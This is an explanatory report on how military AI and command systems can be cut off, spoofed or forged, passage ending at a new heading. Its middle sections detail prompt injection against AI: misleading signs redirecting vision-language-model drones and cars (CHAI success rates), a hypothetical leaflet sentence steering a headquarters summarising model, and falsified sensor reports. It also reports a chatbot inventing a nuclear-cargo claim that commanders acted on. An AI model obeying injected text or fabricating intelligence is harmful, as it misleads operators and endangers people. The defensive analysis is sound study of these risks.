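Ukrainians deceived Russian soldiers who were trying to get back onto Starlink, according to the defense ministry's account in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's defense ministry reports successful operation targeting Russian Starlink terminals* (2026). The 256th Cyber Assault Division, InformNapalm investigators and the activist Serhii Sternenko led the Russians to believe they had found a way around the restrictions. Through a bot, the group collected data on 2,420 terminals and their exact locations. Users also donated $5,870, which Sternenko said he would spend on drones. The ministry said the terminals no longer worked and that it had handed over the coordinates "for further action".

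All of this comes from the people who ran the operation or from the ministry that praised it. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian troops in Ukraine tricked into revealing battlefield locations* (2026) also reports a statement from the same group that 31 Ukrainians had approached the service offering to help Russians register. It is plausible that Russians used the service, but the figure of 2,420 rests on the ministry's word and could include duplicates, invented entries and terminals that had since moved. The ministry's phrase "further action" is too vague to count as a claim that strikes followed, and no strike on those positions is confirmed.

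Some of the evasion was real. Ukrainian officials alleged that Russians were threatening the families of prisoners of war into registering terminals. The SSU, Ukraine's security service, says it exposed two agents who used forged Ukrainian passports and a post office employee's help to register 76 terminals for Russia. A whitelist is no more reliable than the identity checks behind it, but 76 terminals would replace only a small part of what Russia had lost.

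### The same switch, turned the other way

On the night of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drone crews began losing contact with aircraft that used Starshield, the military version of Starlink. In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), a Greek article that draws on the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, one soldier says his unit first blamed the weather because ordinary Starlink still worked. His unit warned others in time not to take off, but elsewhere crews lost drones worth millions of dollars.

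Someone restricted moving Starshield terminals to 160 kilometres an hour without telling Ukraine. The following day the limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour, then rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). The Financial Times had reported that Washington was threatening to halt intelligence sharing and block arms deliveries unless Kyiv stopped striking Russian refineries (Meduza, *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning*, 2026). Unlike the hackers who disabled Viasat's network in 2022, whoever limited Starshield already had control of the system and did not need to break in.

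Who made the decision is still disputed. Musk and American officials each said that only the other side could have made it. Reuters reported that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Korea Times' *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal; Musk says Kyiv violated terms* (2026). On 24 October, the day full service returned, Musk accused Ukraine of using Starlink for offensive strikes and wrote, "That loophole was closed last week." Some outlets took this as an admission. On 12 November President Zelensky said the cap was back, as Telegraf's *Starshield снова ограничили* reports. By early December American officials were still denying any deliberate cut, and senators from both parties had asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Израелски „Старлинк" за Украйна вместо американския?*.

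A speed cap hurts interceptor drones most, because they have to catch jet-powered attack drones. An officer told CNN that connections dropped for 10 to 15 seconds at a time (WSVN, *Ukraine’s defense ministry says access to Starshield has been restored*), long enough for a jet drone flying at 480 kilometres an hour to cover 1.3 to 2 kilometres. One colonel called the new interceptors practically useless under the restrictions, according to Digi24's *De ce restricțiile impuse utilizării Starlink în Ucraina pot însemna dezastru*, citing The Times.

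The measured effect looks smaller. Ukraine's interception rate for jet-powered drones fell from 77% to about 74% between 14 and 24 October, according to the Institute for the Study of War, cited in Cybernews' *Here’s how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine’s defenses* (2026). That drop could be ordinary variation. Guns, fighter aircraft and missiles may also have compensated, or crews may have found ways around the limit. The interception rate also excludes missions that commanders cancelled and reconnaissance drones that did not return.

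Dependence on one company is hard to undo, and a military version of its service only partly helps. Starshield satellites can pass data by laser through the far larger Starlink network, according to *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád* from the Czech public broadcaster's ČT24. A worldwide failure like the one in August 2025 could therefore disrupt both services, even though the commercial one kept working in October when the military one was restricted.

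The alternatives to Starlink each have drawbacks. HiSky, an Israeli system that Ukrainian drones reportedly use, covers the European part of Russia but has too little capacity for good live video. A Ukrainian company has one test satellite in orbit and says that continuous coverage of the country would take at least 100. Sternenko says that drones using a different link reached a target that no Starlink drone could reach that day, although his own foundation introduced that link. *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) describes other armed forces that are also looking for a replacement.

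### Hold, return, land or continue

Most lost-link behaviour is a version of four choices, and each makes good sense after an accident.

| Behaviour | Why it suits an accident | What it costs if somebody cut the link on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hold (circle, hover or drift) | Many links come back within seconds | The vehicle uses up its battery or fuel where the opponent wants it, and is easy to hit |
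| Return to base | The owner keeps the vehicle | The mission ends, and anyone watching can follow the vehicle towards its launch site |
| Land or shut down | A vehicle out of control does not wander into a town or an airliner | The opponent may capture the vehicle, its data and its radio |
| Continue | A brief fault does not waste the mission | Nobody can correct the vehicle or call it back |

An opponent who can cut the link can also choose when the drones' lost-link behaviour starts. If every drone in a fleet turns home after losing contact, the opponent can send the whole fleet home by cutting the link. If thirty drones turn back together, their own side's air defence must also identify all thirty at once, without being able to query them over the link.

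A reconnaissance drone with an hour of battery that works 25 minutes from its base can circle for ten minutes and still get home. Holding therefore covers a short dropout but would not have covered the Navy's outage. If the drone holds for longer, it comes down before it reaches base. The Navy's boats were adrift for an hour off California, which was embarrassing, but the same outage in a strait within range of enemy missiles could have led to the loss of the whole group.

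Designers also have to decide how long a link must be silent before the vehicle treats it as lost. A five-second threshold would have ended a mission at each of the dropouts that Ukrainian crews reported in October, but with a two-minute threshold, a drone at 160 kilometres an hour flies more than five kilometres before it reacts. No single setting suits both a passing fault and a deliberate attack, and the vehicle usually cannot distinguish between them.

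Some of these drawbacks can be reduced. An unarmed supply boat can continue on its planned route with little risk to anyone, while an armed drone turns back. The waiting time can also shrink as the battery drains. Russian developers dealt with the risk of capture more crudely, adding extra explosives to Molniya drones in January 2026 so that the Starlink terminal would be destroyed if Ukraine shot the drone down.

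### Flying without a link

The other way to deal with jamming is to rely less on radio. In a fibre-optic drone, a thin cable that unwinds behind the aircraft carries video and orders, so there is no radio signal to jam. The operator can watch the video throughout and break off at any moment. But the drone can only go as far as its cable, which can snag or snap. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian Molniya drones struck vehicles on average 20 to 50 kilometres behind the front after developers had added fibre-optic control and target-acquisition systems. That is well short of the range Starlink allowed.

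Mesh networks let operators keep control of drones over longer distances. An operator can still steer a drone that has lost its own connection if others in the group relay the signal. But the force has to launch many drones with suitable modems together, and the Institute for the Study of War doubts that Russia can use mesh networks to match its Starlink strikes.

Onboard autonomy, in which software recognises the target and steers the drone towards it, needs neither a cable nor neighbouring drones. Jamming makes it attractive because jammers usually stand near what they protect, so a drone is most likely to lose its link in the last stretch of its flight, when the operator would confirm the target. An arrangement that leaves the final decision to a human, like the one Kunertova describes, is therefore most likely to fail when the human is supposed to decide.

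Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that jamming cuts the link to 70 of 100 armed drones in the last minute before they strike. If drones without a link may not strike, only 30 can attack. If software completes the attack for the other 70 and picks the wrong object 5% of the time, the commander gains 66 or 67 correct strikes and causes three or four wrong ones that no operator had a chance to stop. The real error rate could well be higher than in testing, since an enemy will also be trying to mislead the software. Many commanders under pressure from jamming would accept that trade, but the wrong strikes could harm civilians who had no part in the decision.

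As a compromise, the operator can approve a particular target while the link still works, and the software can then continue against that target only, within a small area and for a few minutes. A human still makes the decision, but the scene may change afterwards. If a bus pulls up beside a targeted truck after the link is lost, the operator cannot cancel the strike. Because no video comes back, it may also be difficult to establish later what the drone's sensors detected or why it continued the attack.

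## How could orders that pass through AI be forged?

Forging an order makes a force do what the opponent wants, whereas cutting its command link only keeps it from hearing its commander. An opponent can attempt a forgery in three ways. It can send a false message over the link that appears to come from a legitimate sender. It can send a false position signal, so that the vehicle carries out a genuine order in the wrong place. Or it can use a genuine message from an honest sender to carry content that misleads the AI reading it. Cryptography works well against false messages on the link and helps military receivers resist false position signals, but it does almost nothing against misleading content.

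### False messages and false positions

Taking over the link to a cheap civilian drone can be simple. Shrestha and colleagues describe an attacker who jams the radio until the drone loses its controller, then connects it to his own. Commands to military drones normally carry a cryptographic check that an outsider cannot produce, but the United States did not always encrypt what the aircraft sent back. In 2009 American forces in Iraq found video from Predator drones on militants' laptops. The militants could watch it because it was sent unencrypted, but they could not steer the aircraft, because that required a command it would accept.

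A position signal is easier to forge because most civilian receivers accept it from any transmitter. Shrestha and colleagues note that the satellite signals civilian drones use are unencrypted.

The best-known claim of such an attack is Iran's account of how it captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in December 2011, which is still disputed. Iran certainly had the aircraft. It showed the drone almost intact on television, and President Obama asked for it back. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the command link, which left the drone on autopilot, and had then fed it false positions until it landed in Iran as though it were at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction.

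The engineer's account explains why the aircraft was in one piece, but it fits less well with the drone's navigation equipment. American military aircraft can use encrypted satellite signals that are much harder to counterfeit, and the drone probably had inertial sensors as well. A drone that lost its link and came down gently on its belly might also look intact from above, and Iran kept the underside covered when it showed the drone on television. The public evidence is not enough to tell which account is right.

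The effect on a civilian drone is better documented. In June 2012 Todd Humphreys and his team at the University of Texas at Austin spoofed a small helicopter drone, first in the university's stadium and then at White Sands in New Mexico. At White Sands, false signals sent from roughly 600 metres away made the drone calculate that it was climbing, so it descended, and a safety pilot took over before it hit the ground. The demonstration made Iran's claim more plausible but did not confirm it, because the target was a hovering civilian aircraft at short range with an unencrypted receiver.

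By 2025, feeding drones false positions was routine in Ukraine. Ukrainian electronic-warfare units did this to send Russian long-range drones off course, and Russia fitted antennas that suppress signals arriving from the ground. On 10 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland. The chief of Belarus's general staff said electronic warfare had sent drones off course, while the Polish government called the incursion deliberate. Radar cannot settle the dispute because a diverted drone and one sent deliberately can follow the same track, so investigators would need the route stored on board.

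*α³-SecBench* (2026), a test suite for drones that language models control, includes false satellite positions among its sensor attacks and notes that they are hard to detect because they resemble ordinary noise. Detectors exist, but they are often tested in easier conditions than those of a battlefield. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that did well at recognising false signals imitating China's BeiDou satellites, including in flights with three drones, but its designers had inserted those signals in software instead of transmitting them over the air.

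### Words in the camera's view

Some research drones and cars have a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in words, between the camera and the controls. Because the model can read, it takes in words in the scene along with its owner's instructions. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could redirect a vehicle using only a sign. The targets were research software, simulations and a small laboratory car, not fielded weapons.

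Burbano and colleagues ran three tasks with GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and with InternVL, a smaller open model that can run on a vehicle's own computer. In the first, a drone making an emergency landing has to pick the safer of two roofs. In the second, a published tracking system called CloudTrack looks for a particular police car from the air. In the third, a published driving system called DriveLM decides from photographs of real streets what a car should do next. An attack counted as a success when the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The table shows the results on pictures not used to design the signs.

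| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a safe roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Find the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Decide what the car does | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL often gave the wrong answer even when no sign was present, so in the driving task the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. The more capable model was easier to redirect, probably because it reads text better.

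The team compared CHAI with SceneTAP, an earlier method that writes a misleading sign for one known picture and does not refine it. On the pictures used to design the attacks, SceneTAP misled GPT-4o about the roofs 6% of the time, while CHAI did so 73% of the time. The gap was much smaller in the search for the police car, where SceneTAP succeeded 77% of the time and CHAI 92%. The paper's introduction gives 95.5% for CHAI on that task, which is higher than its main results, and UC Santa Cruz's article on the work, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, gives 68.1% for the landing task. These discrepancies are small compared with the attack's effect.

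The landing task also ran in a flight simulator, where the drone's decisions determined what it saw next. The drone landed on the safe roof every time when there was no sign, but it landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when a sign there labeled that roof safe.

The test on a real vehicle used a small robotic car in a university building, with a second car parked in its way, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o output a command to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the parked car and 92.5% with a sign beside it. For InternVL, the rates were 17%, 54% and 42%. In one case GPT-4o's explanation mentioned a possible collision if the vehicle moved forward, then cited the sign as a reason to proceed. A safety check that only tests whether the model has detected the obstacle would have passed this answer.

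The attackers had advantages that an enemy might lack. They knew the task and the model's standing instructions, and they could query the same model as often as they liked while designing the sign. A military can remove much of this advantage by keeping its model and instructions secret, but it would lose that protection if it used a commercial model that anybody can query and the instructions leaked.

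Burbano and colleagues propose filters that check the picture or the model's answer for injected instructions, training that makes models less likely to follow signs, and methods that can prove that a model resists changes to a patch of the image. According to UC Santa Cruz, the group also plans to explore authenticating written instructions and checking that they fit the robot's mission. In their paper, the researchers doubt that authentication can work on a public street, where a stranger directing traffic may have a good reason to hold up a sign. It suits a military drone better, because the people entitled to give it orders are few and known in advance.

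A drone that ignored every sign would be safe from forged ones, but it would also ignore real warnings, such as a notice about mines. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, gave seven models an explicit instruction from the user and a scene with text that conflicted with it, then recorded whether the resulting plan followed the instruction or the text. Some of the texts were helpful warnings and others were misleading. Most of the models could read the text well but often left it out of the plan. In the tests without a defence, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading texts and only 3.7% of the helpful ones.

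The results probably differ from CHAI's because CHAI mostly asked a model what to do next, so there was no order for the sign to override. Chang and colleagues gave the model an order first. Plain misleading text then changed GPT-4o's plans for editing a picture only about 8% of the time, and their best reworded version did so 29% of the time. They also hid instructions in noise too faint to notice. This worked in 94% of cases when they had full access to the model's inner workings, but hardly ever carried over to GPT-4o. Stolen model weights would therefore help an attacker a good deal.

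In the paper's defence, one model lists the instructions visible in the scene, a second classifies each as a legitimate warning or not, and the planner receives only that classification. With this defence, misleading texts succeeded at most 3.3% of the time with any of the seven models. The paper's claim that the defence preserves over 95% of helpful cues holds only for the four large commercial models. Two small open models kept about 90% and a third kept only 38%, which matters because a drone is likely to carry a small model.

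### A signed report with one bad sentence

Language models are likely to be used in headquarters before they steer weapons. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) explains that they are appealing because they can summarise narrative text such as debriefs and mission reports, which older rule-based tools have trouble with. The US Army is also moving AI closer to the order itself. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) reports that in exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, a division trained models to sift sensor data and nominate targets, and the commander then decided whether to fire. The exercises used a prototype command platform, and an Army memo had found faults in how the platform controlled users' access. Even perfect access control only establishes who put a report into the system.

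A digital signature does the same for a single message. The sender's device computes a code from the text and a secret key, and the recipient can check that the code matches. A match means the holder of the key signed exactly this text. It does not show whether the text is true or whether every sentence in it is the sender's own.

In a hypothetical case, a reconnaissance platoon finds a leaflet near a river and copies its text into a report. One sentence is written for software, with instructions to record the eastern bridge as safe and send supply convoys across it. The platoon finds this odd but includes it for completeness and signs the report. The signature is valid when the report reaches headquarters, where a summarising model reads it and writes that the eastern bridge is safe. A planning tool connected to the model then proposes a new route for the evening convoy. The opponent has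 influenced the staff's plan without forging a signature or breaking into a computer.

Quotation marks around the leaflet would help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that such delimiters do not fully separate quoted text from the model's instructions. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) describes similar civilian cases. In one, instructions in shared documents and calendar entries made Google's office search tool send data to outsiders. In another, an email assistant stored a malicious message and then wrote it into new emails. A military summary that quoted the leaflet could likewise carry the sentence to the next headquarters and its model.

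Three checks would help the staff, and each stops a different part of the attack.

| Check | Effect on the leaflet | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data from orders | The model that reads reports can fill in a form but cannot reach the planning tool | It may enter "safe" for the bridge |
| Fixed list of permitted actions | Rerouting a convoy is not on the list, so the software refuses | An action on the list may be harmful too |
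| Confirmation by a second channel | An officer radios the platoon, which says it never inspected the bridge | The platoon may be out of reach, or mistaken |

Separating data from orders takes more than telling the model which text is which. In the example, a program without a language model checks the form, accepts only a place, a time, a count and a condition, and labels the entry with its source. The form has no field for the sentence about convoys, but it does have one for the condition of the bridge, so the false report may still get through. The form could require the name of the person who inspected the bridge, so that a blank would warn the staff.

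A list of permitted actions also needs testing. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) attacked a model called Jev, which writes no text and can only choose from a declared set of actions. The attacks shifted the probabilities it gave to different actions but did not produce widespread hijacking. That is encouraging, but according to the study, restricting the outputs does not by itself establish resistance to prompt injection. If the planning tool may mark a bridge as open or closed, the leaflet's author only has to make it choose the wrong one.

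Confirming reports through a second channel catches both the rerouting and the false fact, but it takes people's time. If a headquarters receives 200 reports a day and each call takes three minutes, confirming all of them would take ten hours. If the software proposes a change of route, target or status in 12 of them, confirming only those would take 36 minutes. The second channel also has to be independent. If staff message the platoon through the same C2 software and an assistant replies by summarising the same report, the reply would repeat the error and look like confirmation.

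### Checking the content

Numbers are easier to check than sentences because a defender can often work out roughly what they should be. Homaei and colleagues simulated three drones collecting data from 20 ground sensors, with a language model choosing which sensors to visit. The attacker altered the sensors' reports to make some look more urgent. Checking each report's origin stopped an attacker who altered reports in transit, but not one who controlled the software that wrote them, because the false reports then had valid credentials.

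Further checks compared each report with independent estimates. The defence estimated signal loss from the positions of the drone and sensor, battery charge from earlier visits, and the data backlog from how much data could plausibly have arrived. An attacker could exaggerate signal loss by only about 2.5% without being detected, or 5% with a noisier receiver. The limit on the backlog was looser, at 20% once a drone had visited the sensor.

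With no defence, the attacker got exactly the schedule he wanted in 6.6% of time slots, compared with 0.1% with the detectors. But the system replaced each rejected report with the last one it had accepted, and losses were 79% higher with one detector and 74% higher with the other than with no defence. A separate check made sure that the finished schedule left no sensor unvisited for too long. It did not detect attacks, but it reduced the damage from the attack by 37.5%. A headquarters that discards a doubtful report and treats yesterday's figures as current could do itself similar harm.

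Reports can degrade an AI model's military planning just by contradicting one another. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 combat scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and scored their decisions from 0 to 1. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.74 with 40% of it removed, and 0.48 with 40% replaced by conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. The models tended to pick one version and ignore the conflict instead of weighing the sources or becoming more cautious.

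The researchers ran the tests in January and February 2026. Three of the nine models, GPT-5.4 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also scored every model's answers, including their own, using checklists that military law experts had designed. The exact scores are therefore less reliable than the comparison between missing and contradictory reports. That comparison suggests that dropping a doubtful report and marking the gap would often be safer than giving the report to the model. This is consistent with the drone simulation, where the damage came from filling the gap with old data.

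The way a claim is presented can also hide where it came from. Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine*, relaying a CNN report, describes an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii who asked a chatbot about a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot invented the claim that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst used AI again to turn the claim into a standard intelligence briefing, commanders trusted it, and armed personnel were ready to board the ship before somebody intervened. No opponent caused this error, but one could try to produce the same sequence deliberately. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* notes that militaries mix secret intelligence with commercial and public material to make AI systems more useful, and that forged documents and synthetic images can enter with that material. If the briefing had given the original source of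 each statement, the commanders would have seen that the nuclear claim had none.

### Faked commanders

A forger can also imitate the commander instead of attacking the software. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms appeared on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24, which confirmed it had been hacked. Zelensky answered the same day with a video of his own, and Meta removed the fake from its platforms. There is no sign that any unit obeyed.

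The fake was crude, with a head that sat badly on its body, and Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might come. Forgeries have since improved and soldiers cannot count on seeing the flaws, so the warning and the quick denial are the parts of that defence worth keeping. Faking a voice takes even less source material than faking a video. In July 2025 the US State Department warned that somebody had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress.

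Armed forces have long guarded against impersonation by not accepting an order just because the speaker looks or sounds right. Instead, the recipient calls back on a known line or asks for a code agreed in advance. If software transcribes spoken orders for a C2 system, this check has to come before transcription, because the text looks the same whether the voice was real or faked.

Requiring a second channel to confirm orders, however, gives the opponent a new target, because jamming that channel delays genuine orders as well as forged ones. Commanders could ask for less proof of an order to stop than of an order to strike, since a needless pause usually does less harm than a wrong attack. But a forged order to stop can also be dangerous, as with the fake Zelensky. A workable rule would let a unit hold fire for a few minutes while it checks an unconfirmed message, but never let it stop defending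 on the strength of that message alone. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, finds that research on military AI has paid little attention to how disrupting it could threaten stability between states. That gap also matters for the recipient of a genuine order, who may refuse it because the last one was fake.

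## Which physical parts do these systems depend on, and how have such parts been sabotaged?

The checks that catch forged orders run on computers that need buildings, electricity, cables and components from outside suppliers. An opponent who damages any of these can stop an AI system without touching its software. Data centres behind the front line are the largest of these physical parts and the hardest to hide, and Iranian drones hit several in March 2026.

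### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider, rents out computing power and storage from clusters of data centres called regions. Each region has at least three physically separate availability zones, so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. In the first days of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones damaged the AWS regions in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain.

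Reports disagree about how many sites the drones hit, so the best guide is Amazon's own statement, posted in the first hours of 3 March. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status updates, includes it. Drones directly struck two facilities in the UAE, and a strike close to a facility in Bahrain damaged that one too. The strikes damaged the structures and cut the power, and in some cases the water used on the fires did further harm. Some later counts differ because they describe a later stage. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), an AFP report from September, counts only the sites that Amazon could not restart, several in Bahrain and one in the UAE.

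Two of the three UAE zones were badly impaired. The third kept running, but some of its services faltered because they relied on the other two. In Bahrain, one zone lost power. Customers in both regions had trouble with rented servers, stored files, databases and the website for managing their accounts. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports effects on the public, including failures in banking, payments and delivery apps.

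Amazon's engineers repaired some of this remotely by sending requests to undamaged sites and changing the storage software so that it could work with fewer sites. They could not repair the buildings remotely, and the expected recovery time kept growing. The April estimate in the table comes from *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the outage log of MongoDB, a database company with customers in both regions. The September entry comes from Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

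| Date in 2026 | What Amazon expected or reported |
|---|---|
| 2 March, morning | Recovery in Bahrain will take "many hours" |
| 2 March, afternoon | At least a day |
| 30 April | Several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in Bahrain, or only in one UAE zone, is beyond recovery |

Service in Bahrain got worse after the first strike. Markovic writes that the disruption of a second zone in April took the whole region offline. The outage may have begun a little earlier, since MongoDB recorded by 1 April that its customers' databases there no longer worked and that nobody could restore backups from them. Amazon acknowledged that the damage exceeded what its spare sites could absorb. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that service was still missing in Bahrain and parts of the UAE in late October. Status pages were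 misleading in the meantime. Pingoru's copy marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, and MongoDB marked its own entry as resolved in September while stating that the problem continued.

Nobody has shown publicly that the strikes affected any military AI. Kahn reports that US forces run some of their work on AWS, including Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran targeted the Bahrain site because such centres support the enemy's military. That may explain the choice of target, but it doesn't show what was running there, and AWS declined to comment.

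DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* reports that AWS did not directly answer whether military work ran at the three sites, and that the Pentagon did not immediately respond. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps classified and sensitive government operations in the United States, although contractors' data might have been in the Gulf. If he is right, the direct loss to US forces was probably small. Bahrain's government may have lost more, because AWS publications suggest it had moved about 85% of its data to the region that went offline.

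### Spare capacity and distance

The zones in an AWS region lie within 100 kilometres of one another, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). They are close enough to keep their copies of the data in step, since light in a fibre covers 100 kilometres in about half a millisecond, and far enough apart that a fire in one cannot spread to another. But a drone raid can reach all of them. The guards, fences and cameras at the sites do not stop drones, because AWS designed them to keep out intruders on the ground.

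Spare capacity costs more when it has to cover the loss of more sites. Suppose a service needs 300 servers and runs in three zones. To survive the loss of any one zone, each zone needs 150 servers so that the other two can supply 300, and the owner pays for 450. To survive the loss of any two, each zone needs 300 and the owner pays for 900. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report, gives an estimate of at least $50 billion for each gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity. At that price, an owner who needs one gigawatt would pay $25 billion extra to cover the loss of one zone and $100 billion extra to cover the loss of two.

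A copy in a distant region proved more useful in the Gulf. MongoDB told customers with copies in several regions that they might notice little or no effect, and according to Markovic, Amazon said that most of its customers had moved before the losses became permanent. Keeping a copy of the data abroad is much cheaper than running a second set of computers there, but anyone who relies on the copy alone must find or rent computers in an emergency.

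Distance also adds delay. A signal needs about 50 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometres through fibre and back, before any computing starts. This hardly matters for a program that summarises reports, but an interceptor drone closing on its target at 150 metres a second travels 7.5 metres in that time. Sending data abroad can also conflict with the law. The UAE, which generally has strict rules about keeping data at home, had to let some organisations send theirs abroad. A defence ministry would find that harder, since it can only send secret files to an ally it trusts.

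Owners can also protect the sites they have. EnterpriseAM cites a Reuters report that the UAE may spread its planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country, although the plan is not final. An attacker would then need more drones to do the same damage, but each site would need its own power, cooling and guards. Emirati officials have also suggested building data centres underground, which would add to an already enormous cost. Underground data centres would still have to get rid of their heat, and an attacker can take a data centre offline by knocking out some of its cooling units, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes. Owners could also put drone defences near the sites. But Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war, so those defences could be overwhelmed, and their interceptors would not be available to protect anything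 else.

An army can also put computers in shipping containers and move them. The main drawback is the fuel they need. A hypothetical container whose computers and cooling draw 100 kilowatts would need about 650 litres of diesel a day, or nearly four tonnes a week, if its generator burns 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour. Trucks have to bring that fuel, and the generator's heat makes the container easier to find with a thermal camera. A smaller model that runs on a tenth of the power would need a tenth of the fuel, but it would probably do the job less well. Containers are therefore better suited to a few tasks that a headquarters can't interrupt than to everything it does in the cloud.

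### Cables and ground stations

Spreading computers out makes the force more dependent on the cables between them. Gorman says other data centres can sometimes replace lost computing capacity, but he treats damage to the routes that would carry the work there as a separate problem. He told DefenseScoop that data centres in the region have multiplied faster than the variety of international fibre routes. According to Kahn, seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. In March 2026 fighting threatened both that route and the Strait of Hormuz.

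A second cable helps only if it takes a different route. If two cables come ashore at the same landing station, one missile can disable both. A longer route through another country avoids this, but it costs money and adds delay. Satellites can replace a cable for orders and short reports, but they carry far less data, so a headquarters has to decide beforehand which traffic goes first.

Satellite links also depend on ground stations. Their antennas need a clear view of the sky, so the owner can bury the computers but not the antennas. Having several stations far apart reduces the damage from losing one. Drone crews have a similar problem because their transmitters can reveal where they are. They can place the antenna some distance away and connect it by cable, which protects the crew better than the equipment but gives them more to carry and set up.

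### The pagers and radios in Lebanon

Israel tampered with pagers and hand-held radios before members of the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah received them. On 17 September 2024, thousands of the pagers exploded across Lebanon and Syria, and hundreds of the radios exploded the next day. The Lebanese government counted 42 dead, at least 12 of them civilians, and estimates of the injured range from 3,500 to 4,000. An unnamed Hezbollah official said that injuries had put 1,500 fighters out of action.

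Hezbollah had moved to pagers because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones. A simple pager receives messages without transmitting, so it reveals little about its owner's location. The move was a sensible response to surveillance, but it left much of the organisation relying on one type of device from one source. The radios might have served as a backup, but they failed too because the attacker had reached both supply chains. Neither device had a design fault that would have alerted Hezbollah to the sabotage.

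On 20 September, three days after the pagers exploded, Israeli aircraft hit an apartment building in Beirut where commanders of the Redwan Force, Hezbollah's elite unit, were meeting. The strike killed Ibrahim Aqil, who led the force, and at least 44 other people, including civilians. Israel began a wide air campaign on 23 September, killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in a strike on 27 September, and sent troops into Lebanon on 1 October.

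This timing suggests that the explosions made it harder for Hezbollah to organise before the bombing, but does not prove that the bombing depended on them. Israel had killed another senior commander, Fuad Shukr, two months earlier, when the pagers still worked. The explosions probably also damaged trust, since after the second day anyone in Hezbollah with an intact device had good reason to stop using it. An armed force that found a sabotaged flight controller in one of its drones would similarly have to ground the others of that type until it had checked them.

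### Checking where parts come from

The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, which said that a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. Buyers could therefore learn little from the brand about who had handled the devices. A record of origin lists each company that made, stored or shipped a part, so a buyer can look for an unfamiliar name or a gap. Like a signed report, it shows who vouched for the part but not what is inside. Accepting only documented parts also costs money, because the buyer has fewer sellers to choose from and often waits longer.

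Inspection can reveal tampering that doesn't show up in the paperwork, but how many units a buyer needs to inspect depends on how many were altered. If a saboteur alters every unit in a delivery of 5,000, taking one apart is enough, as long as the inspector knows what the inside should look like. If only five are altered, an inspector who takes apart 100 at random has about a one in ten chance of finding any of them, and may leave 100 devices unusable. Inspectors need a trustworthy unit for comparison, and they should check devices meant for commanders especially carefully, because a few altered units would do the most harm there.

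Labor is the larger expense when inspecting cheap drones. If a technician earning $50 an hour spends two hours on a $500 drone, the inspection adds 20% to its price. For a force that loses thousands of drones a month, those hours would also delay deliveries to the front. Checking a sample from each batch is a reasonable compromise. A full inspection makes more sense for a command server, which will run for years and where a bad part could do harm that far outweighs the cost of the inspection.

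A buyer can also split an order between two makers that share no critical parts, so that tampering at one leaves the other's devices working. The force then has to stock two sets of spares and batteries and train people on both types of device. Buying from two brands doesn't guarantee this protection, because both can easily contain the same chip.

### One wrong bit in a model

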